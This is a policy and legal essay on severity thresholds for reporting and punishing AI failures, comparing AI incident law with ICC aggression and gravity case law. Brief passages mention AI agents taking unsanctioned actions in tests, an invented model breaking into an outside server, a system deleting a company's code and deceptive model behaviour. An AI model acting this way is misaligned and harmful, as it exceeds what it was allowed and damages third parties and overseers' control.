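# Severity thresholds for AI failures: when an incident must be reported and when it can be punished

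## What a severity threshold decides

A severity threshold is the level of seriousness a failure must reach before a legal duty or a penalty applies to it. Such thresholds are common in laws about accidents. An American employer, for example, must report a worker's death to the government but not a bruised thumb. Legislators have begun to set thresholds for artificial intelligence too. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to report a "serious incident", and laws in California and New York require developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident". A company can usually fix a failure below the threshold without telling anyone.

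### From tolerated to punished

The response to a failure can stop at any of several steps. People may tolerate it. The company may have to log it in its own records or report it to an authority. The authority may investigate, and a regulator or court may punish someone. Each step can have its own severity threshold, as in the American rules on workplace injuries.

ACOEM's *Occupational Medicine*, guidance from the American professional body for occupational doctors, describes how an employer's duty to record and report an injury depends on its severity. An injury that needs only basic first aid generally stays out of the employer's log, while one that needs a licensed medical provider generally goes in. The employer must report an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital stay to the government within 24 hours, and a death within 8 hours. Even the purpose of a treatment can matter. A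 lidocaine injection makes an injury recordable if it is given to relieve pain, but may not if it is given to help the doctor see the wound.

Crossing one of these thresholds does not prove blame. OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, tells employers that recording an injury does not prove a violation of its rules. AI law also separates reporting from punishment. A reporting trigger is the set of conditions that oblige a company to tell an authority about a failure, and a sanction trigger is the set that allow an authority or court to impose a penalty. A death that nobody could have prevented might meet a reporting trigger but not a sanction trigger. A company that hides a reportable failure may be fined for not reporting it, even if the failure broke no other rule.

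One practical reason to keep reporting separate from punishment is that people who expect a fine for what they disclose tend to keep quiet. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability. In American aviation, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects safety reports from people in the industry. It removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

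But protection from punishment is not enough by itself to bring in reports. When the railways copied the scheme, 23 of 800 companies joined. Accountability can also help. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful.

### Too high or too low

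A reporting threshold is hard to draft well. If it is too high, the authority never hears of failures that matter, and if it is too low, useless reports bury the useful ones. Wei and Heim describe the ideal as a threshold that captures most of the hazards people could learn from without inundating the system.

Regulators do raise their reporting thresholds when the burden of reports looks too heavy. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, makes companies report crashes that involve automated vehicles. After reviewing these reports, it gave companies longer to report the less severe crashes and added a minimum level of property damage. Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025) put that minimum at $1,000, from 16 June 2025. The EU may do something similar for leaks of personal data. Companies must currently report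 a leak that creates a "risk" to people. The European Commission has proposed changing this to "high risk", with the support of the EU's data protection bodies, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). The proposal had not become law by 20 August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026).

Missed failures are harder to study because nobody reports them. Sometimes a loophole in the law lets them go unreported. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, so companies did not report breaches in which thieves took the encryption key along with the data. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, according to research that Wei and Heim cite.

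In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses of this sort in AI rules. They built an eight-part test for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied it to ten cases. The test worked well on sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. It worked less well on harm that builds up through many small interactions. Reading the EU and Californian laws alongside their results, they found drafting choices likely to hide failures: most triggers require confirmed harm, the laws treat each event separately, and some terms refer to things no company can measure. They tested only ten cases and concede that other assessors might have judged them differently, but anyone can check the drafting problems against the statutes.

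Gomez and colleagues also describe a situation in which both errors are a risk at once. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, meaning an ongoing, low-level harm across many people with no single event to report. If the law treats it as reportable, the trigger is met every day and soon becomes meaningless, but if the law leaves it out, the authority receives no information about it.

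### Character, gravity and scale

Seriousness has at least three parts, and people who disagree about where a line belongs are often thinking of different ones.

Character is the kind of breach or harm, whatever its size. Most governments would want to know if a chatbot helped a user make a chemical weapon, even if the user gave up the next day. Gomez and colleagues would escalate such a case at once. They model this on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

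Gravity is how severe the breach and its consequences are. Wei and Heim list a case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code, causing a great loss to a single victim.

Scale is how many people, places or systems a failure affects, and for how long. One false claim in one chatbot reply hardly matters, but the failure is more serious when ten major chatbots repeat the claims of a pro-Kremlin website network 33% of the time, as an audit cited by Gomez and colleagues found.

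These three are not a complete list. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, draws eleven dimensions of harm from more than thirty legal texts and standards. They include whether the harm can be reversed and whether it has happened yet.

### Harm that happened and harm that could have

The OECD distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards by whether harm has occurred. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights or other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to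 property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

These definitions took more than 18 months of deliberation, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, but they leave open the hardest term, "serious". Perset and Aranda say that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. The definition of an ordinary AI incident sets no minimum amount of harm. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so on a literal reading a loss of one euro is enough to qualify.

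*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy definitions of an AI incident and found that most, including the EU's, are based on harm that has already happened. California's law also counts certain deceptive behaviour by a model, even if it has caused no harm.

Leaving out near misses discards most of the evidence. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. But at those rates, an authority that required a report of every near miss could be flooded with reports. The figures come from medicine, and nobody knows whether AI fails in the same proportions.

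### How common reporting duties are

Many countries have no severity threshold for AI incidents. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) searched the law and official guidance of twenty jurisdictions for rules on general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks). The sample included the EU, Japan, India and Brazil but not the United States or China. In August 2026 they reported 105 provision records on serious-incident reporting. Of these, 27 were operative provisions that impose or recommend a duty, and the other 78 were confirmed absences, meaning a full search found nothing.

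Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, including France and Germany, where EU law binds companies anyway. Of the 27 operative provisions, 19 state no consequence for failing to report, and only 3 give both a deadline and a consequence. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU for model providers to report serious incidents.

They also found no binding duty to report near misses, but they counted only duties that begin with realised harm, so a country they recorded as having no near-miss duty may still have one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) surveyed 24 countries and similarly found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

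### Four invented failures

Four invented cases show how differently a line can treat failures that all sound bad.

- Failure A: a triage system, which sorts patients by urgency, makes an error that leads to one patient's death.
- Failure B: a hiring tool wrongly rejects 40,000 applicants from one ethnic group.
- Failure C: a bank's payment assistant fails for five hours. Of the bank's 500,000 customers, 60,000 lose 2 euros each, and the bank refunds them.
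- Failure D: a model under test breaks into an outside company's server and does no lasting damage.

Failure A has the greatest gravity and the smallest scale, and it is a serious incident under the OECD's definition. Failure B has great scale and a troubling character, but its gravity is debatable, since only some of the 40,000 would have found other work within a week. Failure C affects 12% of the bank's customers and costs 120,000 euros in all, yet no customer is worse off once the refund arrives. It is still an AI incident under the OECD's definition, which sets no minimum severity. Failure D is alarming almost entirely because of its character. If a break-in without lasting damage counts as no harm, Failure D is only a hazard. It is also the most realistic of the four, since the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action across ten test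 runs, as Schwab and colleagues note.

The public would not necessarily hear about the worst failures first. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists the filters between a failure and a public incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record the incident and report it. The report then has to reach the database and fall within its scope. Sudden, dramatic harm to an individual gets through these filters more easily than harm spread across a system. In failure B, for example, each applicant sees one rejection letter, which looks like any other.

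AI incident law is too young to have settled many cases like these. Courts and drafters have argued over such lines longest in two older areas of law, international criminal law and de minimis rules. In international criminal law, negotiators had to decide which uses of armed force are bad enough to make a state's leaders criminals. They settled on violations that are "manifest" by their character, gravity and scale, which is where the three terms come from. Judges at the International Criminal Court must also decide whether a case is grave enough to hear. De minimis rules, named after a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles, let courts and regulators ignore breaches too small to matter.

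The comparison is imperfect because a conviction for aggression can put a person in prison, while an incident report may take a company an afternoon to complete. A threshold that suits the crime would be far too high for the report. The arguments for where to set a threshold carry over better than the thresholds themselves. Lawyers in both fields have had to say whether a single terrible act is enough, and whether a very large number of victims can make up for a very small injury to each.

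## The manifest-violation test: character, gravity and scale judged together

A leader commits the crime of aggression by taking a state into a seriously illegal use of armed force. It is one of four crimes the International Criminal Court (ICC) can try, along with genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Article 8 bis of the Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, defines the crime. Member states added the article in 2010 at a conference in Kampala, Uganda.

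Judges applying Article 8 bis first ask whether a state committed an "act of aggression", meaning armed force against another state's sovereignty, territory or political independence, or force that breaks the UN Charter in some other way. The listed examples include invasion, bombardment and blockade. The judges then ask whether the act "by its character, gravity and scale, constitutes a manifest violation" of the Charter. This second step is the severity threshold. Force below it can still be illegal, and the state is still responsible for it, but no leader is guilty of aggression.

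*The crime of aggression* (2010), the ICC Review Conference's Kampala resolution, also limits guilt to people who effectively control or direct a state's political or military action, so an ordinary soldier in an invading army cannot commit the crime.

### From the 1974 definition to Kampala

The judges at Nuremberg called aggressive war the supreme international crime but did not define it. In 1974, the UN General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression in Resolution 3314 to guide the Security Council. It let the Council decline to find aggression if the acts or their consequences were "not of sufficient gravity" (quoted in Jia 2015, *The Crime of Aggression as Custom*).

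The governments that founded the ICC in 1998 put aggression on its list of crimes but could not agree on a definition. A 2002 draft already contained the three criteria, with "flagrant" where the final text has "manifest". One option in that draft would have confined the crime to wars of aggression and acts that aimed at, or led to, the occupation or annexation of territory. Kress and von Holtzendorff (2010), in *The Kampala Compromise on the Crime of Aggression*, trace what happened next, partly from memory, since both worked for the German delegation at Kampala. A special working group took over in 2003. At a meeting in Princeton in 2006 its members came to prefer "manifest", though nobody seems to have recorded why, and the group finished its proposal in 2009.

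The group split over whether to have a threshold. Many non-aligned countries wanted to use the 1974 list of acts as it stood, while many NATO states insisted on a higher threshold for criminal guilt. According to the group's reports, as described in Wong (2016), *The crime of aggression and public international law*, opponents of the threshold thought that any act meeting the 1974 definition was already serious enough. Supporters wanted to exclude minor border skirmishes and acts whose illegality was open to debate. The negotiators had also copied the 1974 list without the clause on insufficient gravity, and Wong thinks the new threshold partly makes up for such omissions.

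Supporters also had a legal reason, because states had defined the Court's other crimes by following existing customary law, which did not clearly make every illegal use of force a crime. Kress's lecture *ICC Statute Article 8bis* (2017) lists other filters that the negotiators considered: the old term "war of aggression", the UN Charter's term "armed attack", and a requirement that the state intended to annex or occupy territory. Most delegations preferred the broader term "act of aggression", so they kept it and added the threshold. *Ratification and Implementation of the Kampala Amendments on the Crime of Aggression* (2019), a handbook for governments by Liechtenstein's mission to the UN and three partner institutes, calls the threshold a central element of the compromise.

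### Two jobs for one word

The supporters meant "manifest" to exclude breaches that were too small and breaches that were legally doubtful. In Kress's account, gravity and scale exclude the small breaches by measuring how intense the force was, while character excludes the doubtful ones. The ban on force has a clear core and a grey area around it, where competent lawyers disagree about what is legal. His example is a state that strikes first because an attack on it is imminent. Leading authorities have argued for decades over whether the Charter allows this, so in his view a leader who orders a necessary and proportionate strike of this kind commits no manifest violation.

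"Character" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in most debates about severity. It refers mainly to how clearly the act was illegal, and only secondarily to what kind of act it was.

In ordinary English "manifest" means obvious, and an obvious breach need not be a serious one. A patrol that deliberately walks a hundred metres into a neighbouring country has plainly broken the law but done almost no harm, while a bombing campaign can kill thousands of people and still have a respectable legal argument behind it. The drafters answer that character, gravity and scale help set the threshold, so the test does not rely on the word "manifest" alone. That is a fair answer for gravity and scale, which judges can at least compare from case to case, but it depends on "character" having a usable meaning.

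The legal scholar Andreas Paulus called the manifest-violation criterion so indeterminate that it is "almost meaningless". Heller (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of the Crime of Aggression?*, compares the requirement to a Rorschach inkblot, in which scholars see an exception for whichever uses of force they approve of. He credits Kress with the only attempt at a workable standard, under which a use of force is not criminal as long as a reasonable international lawyer could consider it legal. But Heller points out that a government can nearly always find such a lawyer. For example, a respected if controversial scholar has defended Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights, although the ban on annexation is among the best established rules in international law. Heller also asks why lawyers' opinions should decide the matter when states make the law.

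Heller has the stronger argument. Defendants deserve some protection in doubtful cases, since a conviction can mean years in prison, but a court would need a stricter test than whether one expert dissents. For instance, it could ask how many states have accepted the legal argument.

### An objective test

The member states also adopted Elements of Crimes, a checklist of what a prosecutor must prove. Under the Elements, "manifest" is "an objective qualification". The prosecutor must show that the leader knew the facts that made the violation manifest, but not that the leader thought about the law or reached the right conclusion about it. An adviser's assurance that an invasion is legal does not excuse a president who knows that his tanks are crossing a peaceful border to annex a province. "Manifest" here describes the breach, unlike the "manifest" disregard of risk in aviation law, which describes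 a person's fault.

Removing the defence of an honest mistake about the law looks harsh. Kress and von Holtzendorff reply that the threshold already protects leaders in controversial cases, so a separate defence would add little. Their reply depends on how well the character criterion excludes those cases.

The Elements also require that the act of aggression take place, so a leader who plans an invasion that never happens is probably not guilty. Kress and von Holtzendorff doubt that a charge of attempted aggression could cover such a case.

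Alongside the Elements, the Kampala conference adopted seven Understandings on how to read the amendments. Their legal force is uncertain. According to the Liechtenstein handbook, member states gave them no particular status, but they at least indicate what the drafters intended. Two of them concern the threshold, and both began as American proposals.

Understanding 6 requires judges to consider all the circumstances of a case, including the gravity of the acts and their consequences. An earlier version also required them to consider a state's purposes in using force, which would have helped a government that claimed a humanitarian aim. That wording was removed after Iran suggested keeping closer to the 1974 definition.

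### How the parts combine

Understanding 7 deals with how character, gravity and scale relate, and its drafting history explains most of the later dispute. The first version required each of the three to be sufficient "independently". Canada objected that an attack should count if it was definitely manifest on two components and almost manifest on the third. Delegates therefore removed "independently", leaving a requirement that the three components together "must be sufficient to justify a 'manifest' determination". The United States accepted this on condition that a second sentence follow: "No one component can be significant enough to satisfy the manifest standard by itself."

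No court scores these components, but invented scores make the differences easier to see. Suppose judges rate character, gravity and scale from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or higher counts as manifest. An attack that scores 9, 9 and 7 fails the first version and passes the Canadian one. An attack that scores 10, 0 and 0 fails because of the American sentence. Would an attack that scores 10, 10 and 0 pass?

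Wong thinks such an attack can be a manifest violation. She argues that judges should consider all three components but can find a manifest violation on the strength of two. Kress and von Holtzendorff disagree. They point out that a rule against relying on one component does not imply that any two are enough. In their reading, all three must be present, though not to the same degree. They add that only gravity and scale come in degrees. Character is more like a yes-or-no question of whether the illegality is reasonably uncontroversial, and no amount of destruction can make up for real legal doubt.

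The two negotiators' reading fits the text better, because Article 8 bis joins "character", "gravity" and "scale" with "and". They also ran the consultations that produced Understanding 7, so they know what the delegates were told, although their recollections would not bind a judge. Heller regards the question as open.

### Four cases

The table applies both readings to four invented cases. The prose below it explains the ratings.

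| Case | Clearly illegal? | Gravity | Scale | If all three must be present | If two can suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief border crossing | Yes | Very low | Very low | No crime | No crime |
| Bloodless seizure of territory | Yes | Disputed | High | Probably a crime | Crime |
| Large humanitarian intervention | Disputed | High | High | No crime if the legal doubt is real | Possibly a crime |
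| Full invasion | Yes | High | High | Crime | Crime |

In the border crossing, thirty soldiers enter a neighbouring country, stay for an hour and leave without firing. The threshold's supporters most wanted to exclude this sort of incident. Before Kampala, Daniel Nsereko warned that the exclusion would encourage powerful states to launch short, sharp attacks on weaker ones. Wong replies that these attacks remain illegal and that the attacking state remains responsible for them. She is right about the law, but Nsereko was worried about what leaders would do once they no longer feared prison, and a legal rule cannot settle that. It is also unclear whether a court may add many small attacks together.

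Gravity is harder to judge when an army occupies a province of two million people and nobody resists. The seizure has no gravity if the term covers only death and injury, but a great deal if it includes the loss of self-government. Dannenbaum, in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that aggressive war is a crime because it involves killing without justification, and on that view a seizure without deaths is an awkward case. But the list in Article 8 bis includes military occupation, "however temporary", and does not mention casualties. An American tribunal at Nuremberg also set a precedent of sorts after the Second World War when it convicted the German diplomat Ernst von Weizsäcker for his part in the invasion of Bohemia and Moravia, which Germany had occupied in 1939 almost without a fight. His conviction for aggression was later overturned, but on other grounds. A court that counted consequences,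 as Understanding 6 directs, would probably find the seizure grave enough.

In the humanitarian case, several states bomb a government's forces for three months to stop a massacre, without permission from the Security Council. Gravity and scale are both high, so the result depends on character. At Kampala, the United States asked the conference to declare that efforts to prevent genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity were not aggression. The great majority of delegations refused because they were unwilling to settle such a question in the last hours of the conference. Kress and his fellow negotiators warn against treating the refusal as a rejection of the idea itself.

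Kress considers the legality of these interventions a matter of genuine debate, which would put them outside the crime. Heller considers them about as manifest a violation as one could imagine, because only Britain and Denmark have ever affirmed that they are legal, while more than 120 states have insisted that they are not. The dispute over combining components has its largest effect here. Doubt about the law is enough to clear the leaders if the character component must always be met, but they could still be convicted because of the scale of the bombing if two strong components can suffice.

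A full invasion to conquer a neighbour meets the manifest-violation test however the test is read. The invading government will usually offer a legal argument, often self-defence, so even in this case judges need some way to reject a bad argument.

### What courts have decided

The ICC has not yet tried anyone for aggression, so no ICC judgment explains the threshold. Jurisdiction is the main obstacle. Heller explains that, unless the Security Council refers a case, both the attacking state and its victim must be members that have ratified the amendments, and the attacker must not have opted out. Even a case that met these conditions would face the Court's separate gravity test for admissibility.

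Zubova (2026) reports in *How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression* that Ukrainian courts have convicted several Russian and Ukrainian nationals of aggression and have refined the crime's definition and scope to comply with international law.

The first international ruling on the threshold may come from a special tribunal for Russia's war against Ukraine, whose statute uses the wording of Article 8 bis. Thirty-six states and the EU created it in May 2026 (Anderson, 2026, *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its "skeleton phase"*). An adviser to Ukraine's foreign ministry said that its prosecutor will be able to indict Russia's head of state, head of government and foreign minister (BlackSeaNews, *Прокурор спецтрибуналу зможе виголосити Путіну обвинувальний вирок*). But the tribunal needs at least 16 ratifications before it can start work. Ukraine's parliament provided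 the tenth on 25 November 2026 (h.ua, 2026, *Рада ратифікувала приєднання України до угоди про Керівний комітет Спеціального трибуналу*), and President Zelensky has since signed the law (УНН, 2026, *Зеленский подписал закон об участии Украины в руководстве трибунала по преступлению агрессии*). A ruling may also do little to clarify where the threshold lies, because a full-scale invasion is so far above it.

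Other recent uses of force are closer to the threshold. In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Israel said that it was acting against an imminent threat. Kress's example would protect leaders who strike just before an attack, so whether it covers these strikes depends on whether a weapon that Iran might build later counts as an imminent attack. Heller cites a scholar who would go further and exclude from the crime even self-defence against attacks that are not imminent, which would exclude the strikes.

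The American raid on Caracas in January 2026 raises the opposite difficulty. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and left within hours. A raid to arrest a president is hard to justify as self-defence, so the doubt is mostly about gravity and scale. The operation was short, but it removed a country's leader. The ICC is unlikely to rule on either case, because neither Israel nor the United States is a member and the United States could veto a Security Council referral.

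### The test applied to failures A to D

Read literally, Article 8 bis covers none of the four AI failures, because no state used armed force in any of them. Heller thinks even cyberwarfare almost certainly falls outside the definition. But a legislator could borrow the article's structure and punish an executive only for a failure that was a manifest breach of the law by its character, gravity and scale.

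- Failure A, the triage error that leads to one patient's death, would probably not qualify. Its gravity is very high, but it has one victim, and an honest error may break no clear rule. One component cannot suffice alone.
- Failure B, the hiring tool that wrongly rejects 40,000 applicants from one ethnic group, is the best candidate. Its scale is large and the law against ethnic discrimination is clear. The company's best defence would be to show real legal doubt, perhaps by arguing that the tool measured a genuine requirement of the job.
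- Failure C, the five-hour payment failure, would not qualify. Its gravity is negligible, since the bank refunded the small losses, and an outage is often not illegal at all.
- Failure D, the break-in by a model under test, resembles the brief border crossing. The intrusion is plainly wrongful, but it touched one company's server and did no lasting damage.

This rule is defensible for convicting executives, but it would work very badly for reporting, because the authority would hear about the hiring tool and not about the death or the break-in.

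The analogy fails because doubt about whether an act was illegal is a reason to acquit in a criminal trial, but a reason for a company to report, so that the authority can investigate. Requiring that the act take place would also exclude every near miss. Judges can weigh character, gravity and scale after years of gathering evidence, while a company may have only days to decide and may not yet know how many people its system has harmed.

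The objective standard transfers better to AI incidents. A legislator could make the duty to report depend on the facts a company knows, regardless of how the company interprets the law. A developer that knew its model had entered an outside server would then have to report the intrusion, even if its lawyers considered it a harmless test.

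## The gravity requirement at the International Criminal Court

An act can fit the definition of an international crime and still be too minor for the ICC to try. Article 17(1)(d) of the Rome Statute therefore requires judges to rule inadmissible any case that is not grave enough for the Court to pursue. For example, a soldier who steals a bicycle in a conquered town may have committed the war crime of pillage, but few people would want an international court to spend years on his trial.

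The gravity requirement applies to all four of the Court's crimes, so even a manifest act of aggression under Article 8 bis has to meet it. Article 17 uses "gravity" more broadly than Article 8 bis does. Article 8 bis lists gravity alongside character and scale, whereas under Article 17 scale is part of the gravity assessment. The Statute does not define the term, so judges have had to work out its meaning case by case, and their first interpretation stood for only five months.

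### The test that failed

In January 2006 the Prosecutor asked for warrants to arrest two leaders of an armed movement in Ituri, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Thomas Lubanga led the movement, and Bosco Ntaganda was one of its senior commanders. A Pre-Trial Chamber, the panel of judges that handles a case before trial, decided in February that a case was grave enough only if it met three conditions:

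- The conduct was systematic or large-scale. The judges would also consider the "social alarm" it had caused in the international community.
- The suspect was one of the most senior leaders in the situation under investigation.
- The suspect was one of those most responsible, given his own part in systematic or large-scale crimes and his group's part in the crimes of the whole situation.

Lubanga met these conditions and Ntaganda did not. The judges found no evidence that Ntaganda could change the movement's policies or negotiate a ceasefire or peace agreement. They also noted that he commanded only in the military wing of a political movement, which operated only in Ituri.

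The Prosecutor appealed, and in July the Appeals Chamber of the ICC (2006) rejected all three conditions. The requirement of systematic or large-scale conduct contradicted the Statute's article on war crimes, which gives the Court jurisdiction "in particular" over war crimes that form part of a plan, a policy or a large-scale series. The words "in particular" allow jurisdiction over an isolated war crime, and they would be pointless if Article 17 excluded every such crime. The Pre-Trial Chamber had also blurred the difference between war crimes and crimes against humanity, because "systematic" comes from the definition of crimes against humanity.

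The Statute does not mention "social alarm". The appeal judges objected that it depends on how people react to a crime rather than on the crime's gravity. For example, a massacre may cause no alarm if no journalist hears about it.

The Pre-Trial Chamber had defended its focus on leaders as the best way to deter crimes, since leaders are best placed to prevent them. The appeal judges thought it more logical to expect the greatest deterrence if nobody were exempt. They warned that future offenders could escape the Court by hiding their part in high-level decisions, and that people below the top of an organisation can still commit or instigate very serious crimes. The Statute also has a rule on soldiers who follow orders, which would be unnecessary if the Court could try only those who give the orders. The Pre-Trial Chamber had partly taken its seniority condition from the UN tribunals for Yugoslavia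 and Rwanda, but the Security Council had pressed those tribunals to concentrate on senior leaders because the tribunals were closing down.

The appeal judges did not replace the test they rejected, because only the Prosecutor had taken part in the proceedings. One of them, Georghios Pikis, suggested in a separate opinion that the requirement should exclude only wholly marginal cases. The Appeals Chamber adopted much the same idea fourteen years later.

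In 2019 the Court convicted Ntaganda of 18 war crimes and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to 30 years in prison. This makes the rejected test look even worse, because the Pre-Trial Chamber's conditions on seniority would have protected him from all of those charges, including murder and rape. The comparison is still a little unfair to the Chamber, since the 2006 application concerned only child soldiers.

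### Twelve peacekeepers at Haskanita

On 29 September 2007, rebels attacked an African Union peacekeeping base at Haskanita, in Darfur, Sudan. The Prosecutor alleged that they killed twelve peacekeepers, tried to kill eight more, and took vehicles, computers, fuel and money. He charged a rebel commander, Bahar Idriss Abu Garda, with three war crimes.

*The Prosecutor v. Bahar Idriss Abu Garda* (2010) concerned twelve deaths, a small number for a court that also deals with killings in the thousands. Neither side questioned whether the case was grave enough, but the ICC judges chose to examine this themselves. They agreed with the Prosecutor that the nature, manner and impact of an attack are critical, and held that the number of victims should not be the only measure.

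The judges declared the case admissible because of the attack's impact. The peacekeepers had protected civilians around Haskanita, and witnesses said villagers used the base's clinic and sometimes its water. After the attack, the mission suspended its work in the area and later resumed it on a smaller scale. The judges therefore counted the local people who had relied on the peacekeepers as victims, along with the peacekeepers and their families. They found the consequences grave for both groups.

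The judges found the case against Abu Garda grave enough to be admissible, but in the same decision they refused to confirm the charges because the evidence did not sufficiently connect him to the attack. The Prosecutor also charged two other commanders, one of whom apparently died before trial. The case against the other, Abdallah Banda, ended in July 2026 after the prosecution withdrew its charges, according to Radio Dabanga's *ICC Trial Chamber terminates case for Sudan war crimes* (2026).

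### Ten deaths on the Mavi Marmara

In May 2010 Israeli forces boarded the Mavi Marmara, a ship in a flotilla that was trying to bring aid to Gaza through an Israeli blockade. They killed ten passengers and injured about fifty. The ship sailed under the flag of the Comoros, an ICC member, and in 2013 the Comoros referred the raid to the Prosecutor.

In November 2014 Fatou Bensouda, then Prosecutor, declined to investigate. She accepted that there was reason to believe soldiers had committed war crimes, but thought that no case arising from the raid would be grave enough. There were few victims compared with other situations, she saw no sign of a plan to commit crimes, and she considered the effect on people in Gaza limited.

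In July 2015 two of the three pre-trial judges found fault with the Prosecutor's reasoning on nearly every factor and asked her to reconsider. They pointed out that her Office had already prosecuted cases with fewer casualties, including those over the Haskanita attack. They also treated international concern about the raid as a sign of its impact, which comes close to bringing back the "social alarm" criterion that the Appeals Chamber had rejected nine years earlier.

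An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, urged the Prosecutor to appeal. It argued that she should have the primary role in applying the gravity test because only she can see all of the Court's cases. This argument is good for choosing between cases but weaker for applying a legal minimum, because whether one case reaches a minimum should not depend on how bad the others are.

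The dispute went on for another five years. The Appeals Chamber of the ICC (2015) refused to hear the Prosecutor's appeal, and in 2017 she again declined to investigate. In 2018 the pre-trial judges set that decision aside because, according to a 2020 ICC decision, she had "manifestly disregarded" their earlier ruling. The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor against Pre-Trial Chamber I’s Decision* (2019) required the Prosecutor to accept the judges' interpretation of the law but let her decide how much weight each factor deserved and whether to investigate. She declined for a third time in December 2019. The judges rejected the Comoros's last request for review in 2020, ten years after the raid, and nobody has stood trial at the ICC for it.

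### Al Hassan and the factors that emerged

The Appeals Chamber finally explained the requirement in the case of Al Hassan, a member of the Islamic Police in Timbuktu, Mali. The jihadist groups Ansar Dine and Al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb controlled the city from April 2012 to January 2013, and the police enforced the groups' rules on matters such as dress, smoking and alcohol. The Prosecutor brought 13 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity, including torture, rape and persecution, but not murder.

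Al Hassan's lawyers argued that he was a minor police administrator and that the case against him was too small for the Court. They said the pre-trial judges had inflated its gravity by counting crimes unconnected to him, along with 882 people whom the Court had allowed to participate as victims. It was undisputed that the charges involved at least 10 direct victims of forced marriage, sexual slavery and rape, 22 of torture and other ill-treatment, and 60 of sentences passed without due process, as well as 10 protected buildings. The Prosecutor also alleged that the persecution had affected the whole population of Timbuktu and its region.

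In *The Prosecutor v. Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz Ag Mohamed Ag Mahmoud* (2020), the ICC's appeal judges unanimously ruled against Al Hassan. They relied partly on the wording of Article 17, which makes insufficient gravity a ground for turning a case away and so implies that the Court's crimes are normally grave enough. The requirement therefore excludes only "rather unusual cases" in which an act meets every element of a crime but is of "marginal gravity".

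Judges must weigh all the relevant factors together in each case. The judgment mentions these in particular:

- the nature of the crimes, including which human rights they violated
- their scale
- the manner in which the accused and others committed them
- their impact on victims
- the role of the accused and how far he took part
- any discriminatory motive.

Judges may also draw on the Court's sentencing rules, which mention cruelty, the extent of the damage and especially defenceless victims. The number of victims is relevant but not decisive alone. The judgment oddly treats scale as a qualitative factor but the number of victims as a quantitative one. The Prosecutor's policy papers avoid this problem by defining scale to include the number of victims and the spread of the crimes over place and time.

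The appeal judges replied that the number of participants, 882, can give some indication of how many people a crime affected, and that the lower court had not given it much weight. They also allowed judges to consider the wider attack on Timbuktu's civilians, because an act is a crime against humanity only if it forms part of such an attack.

The judges did not accept that Al Hassan's role was minimal. The Prosecutor alleged that he had personally flogged three people, given instructions to other police officers and taken part in arrests. His lawyers had stressed that his contribution was not essential to the crimes, but the Statute also allows the Court to punish people whose assistance was not essential. If Article 17 excluded all such people, that provision would have no use. In 2024 the Court convicted Al Hassan of torture and other crimes, though not of the sexual crimes, and sentenced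 him to ten years in prison.

### A legal minimum and a choice

The Al Hassan judgment makes clear that Article 17(1)(d) sets a minimum, which excludes marginal cases but does not limit the Court to the worst ones. The Prosecutor must still choose among the cases that would pass, because the Office has the money and staff for only a few of them.

The Office explains this choice in its policy papers. Under its 2013 paper on preliminary examinations, the inquiries that precede a full investigation, the Office assesses gravity by scale, nature, manner of commission and impact. Under its 2016 paper on case selection, it uses the same four factors but may apply a stricter test than Article 17 requires. It also considers how responsible each suspect is. Practical matters, such as the likelihood of arrest, also affect which selected cases go first.

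So a suspect's seniority can still be a reason to choose one case over another, even though the Appeals Chamber rejected it as a legal condition in 2006. A suspect can ask judges to dismiss a case that falls below the legal minimum for gravity, but cannot demand dismissal because someone else did worse.

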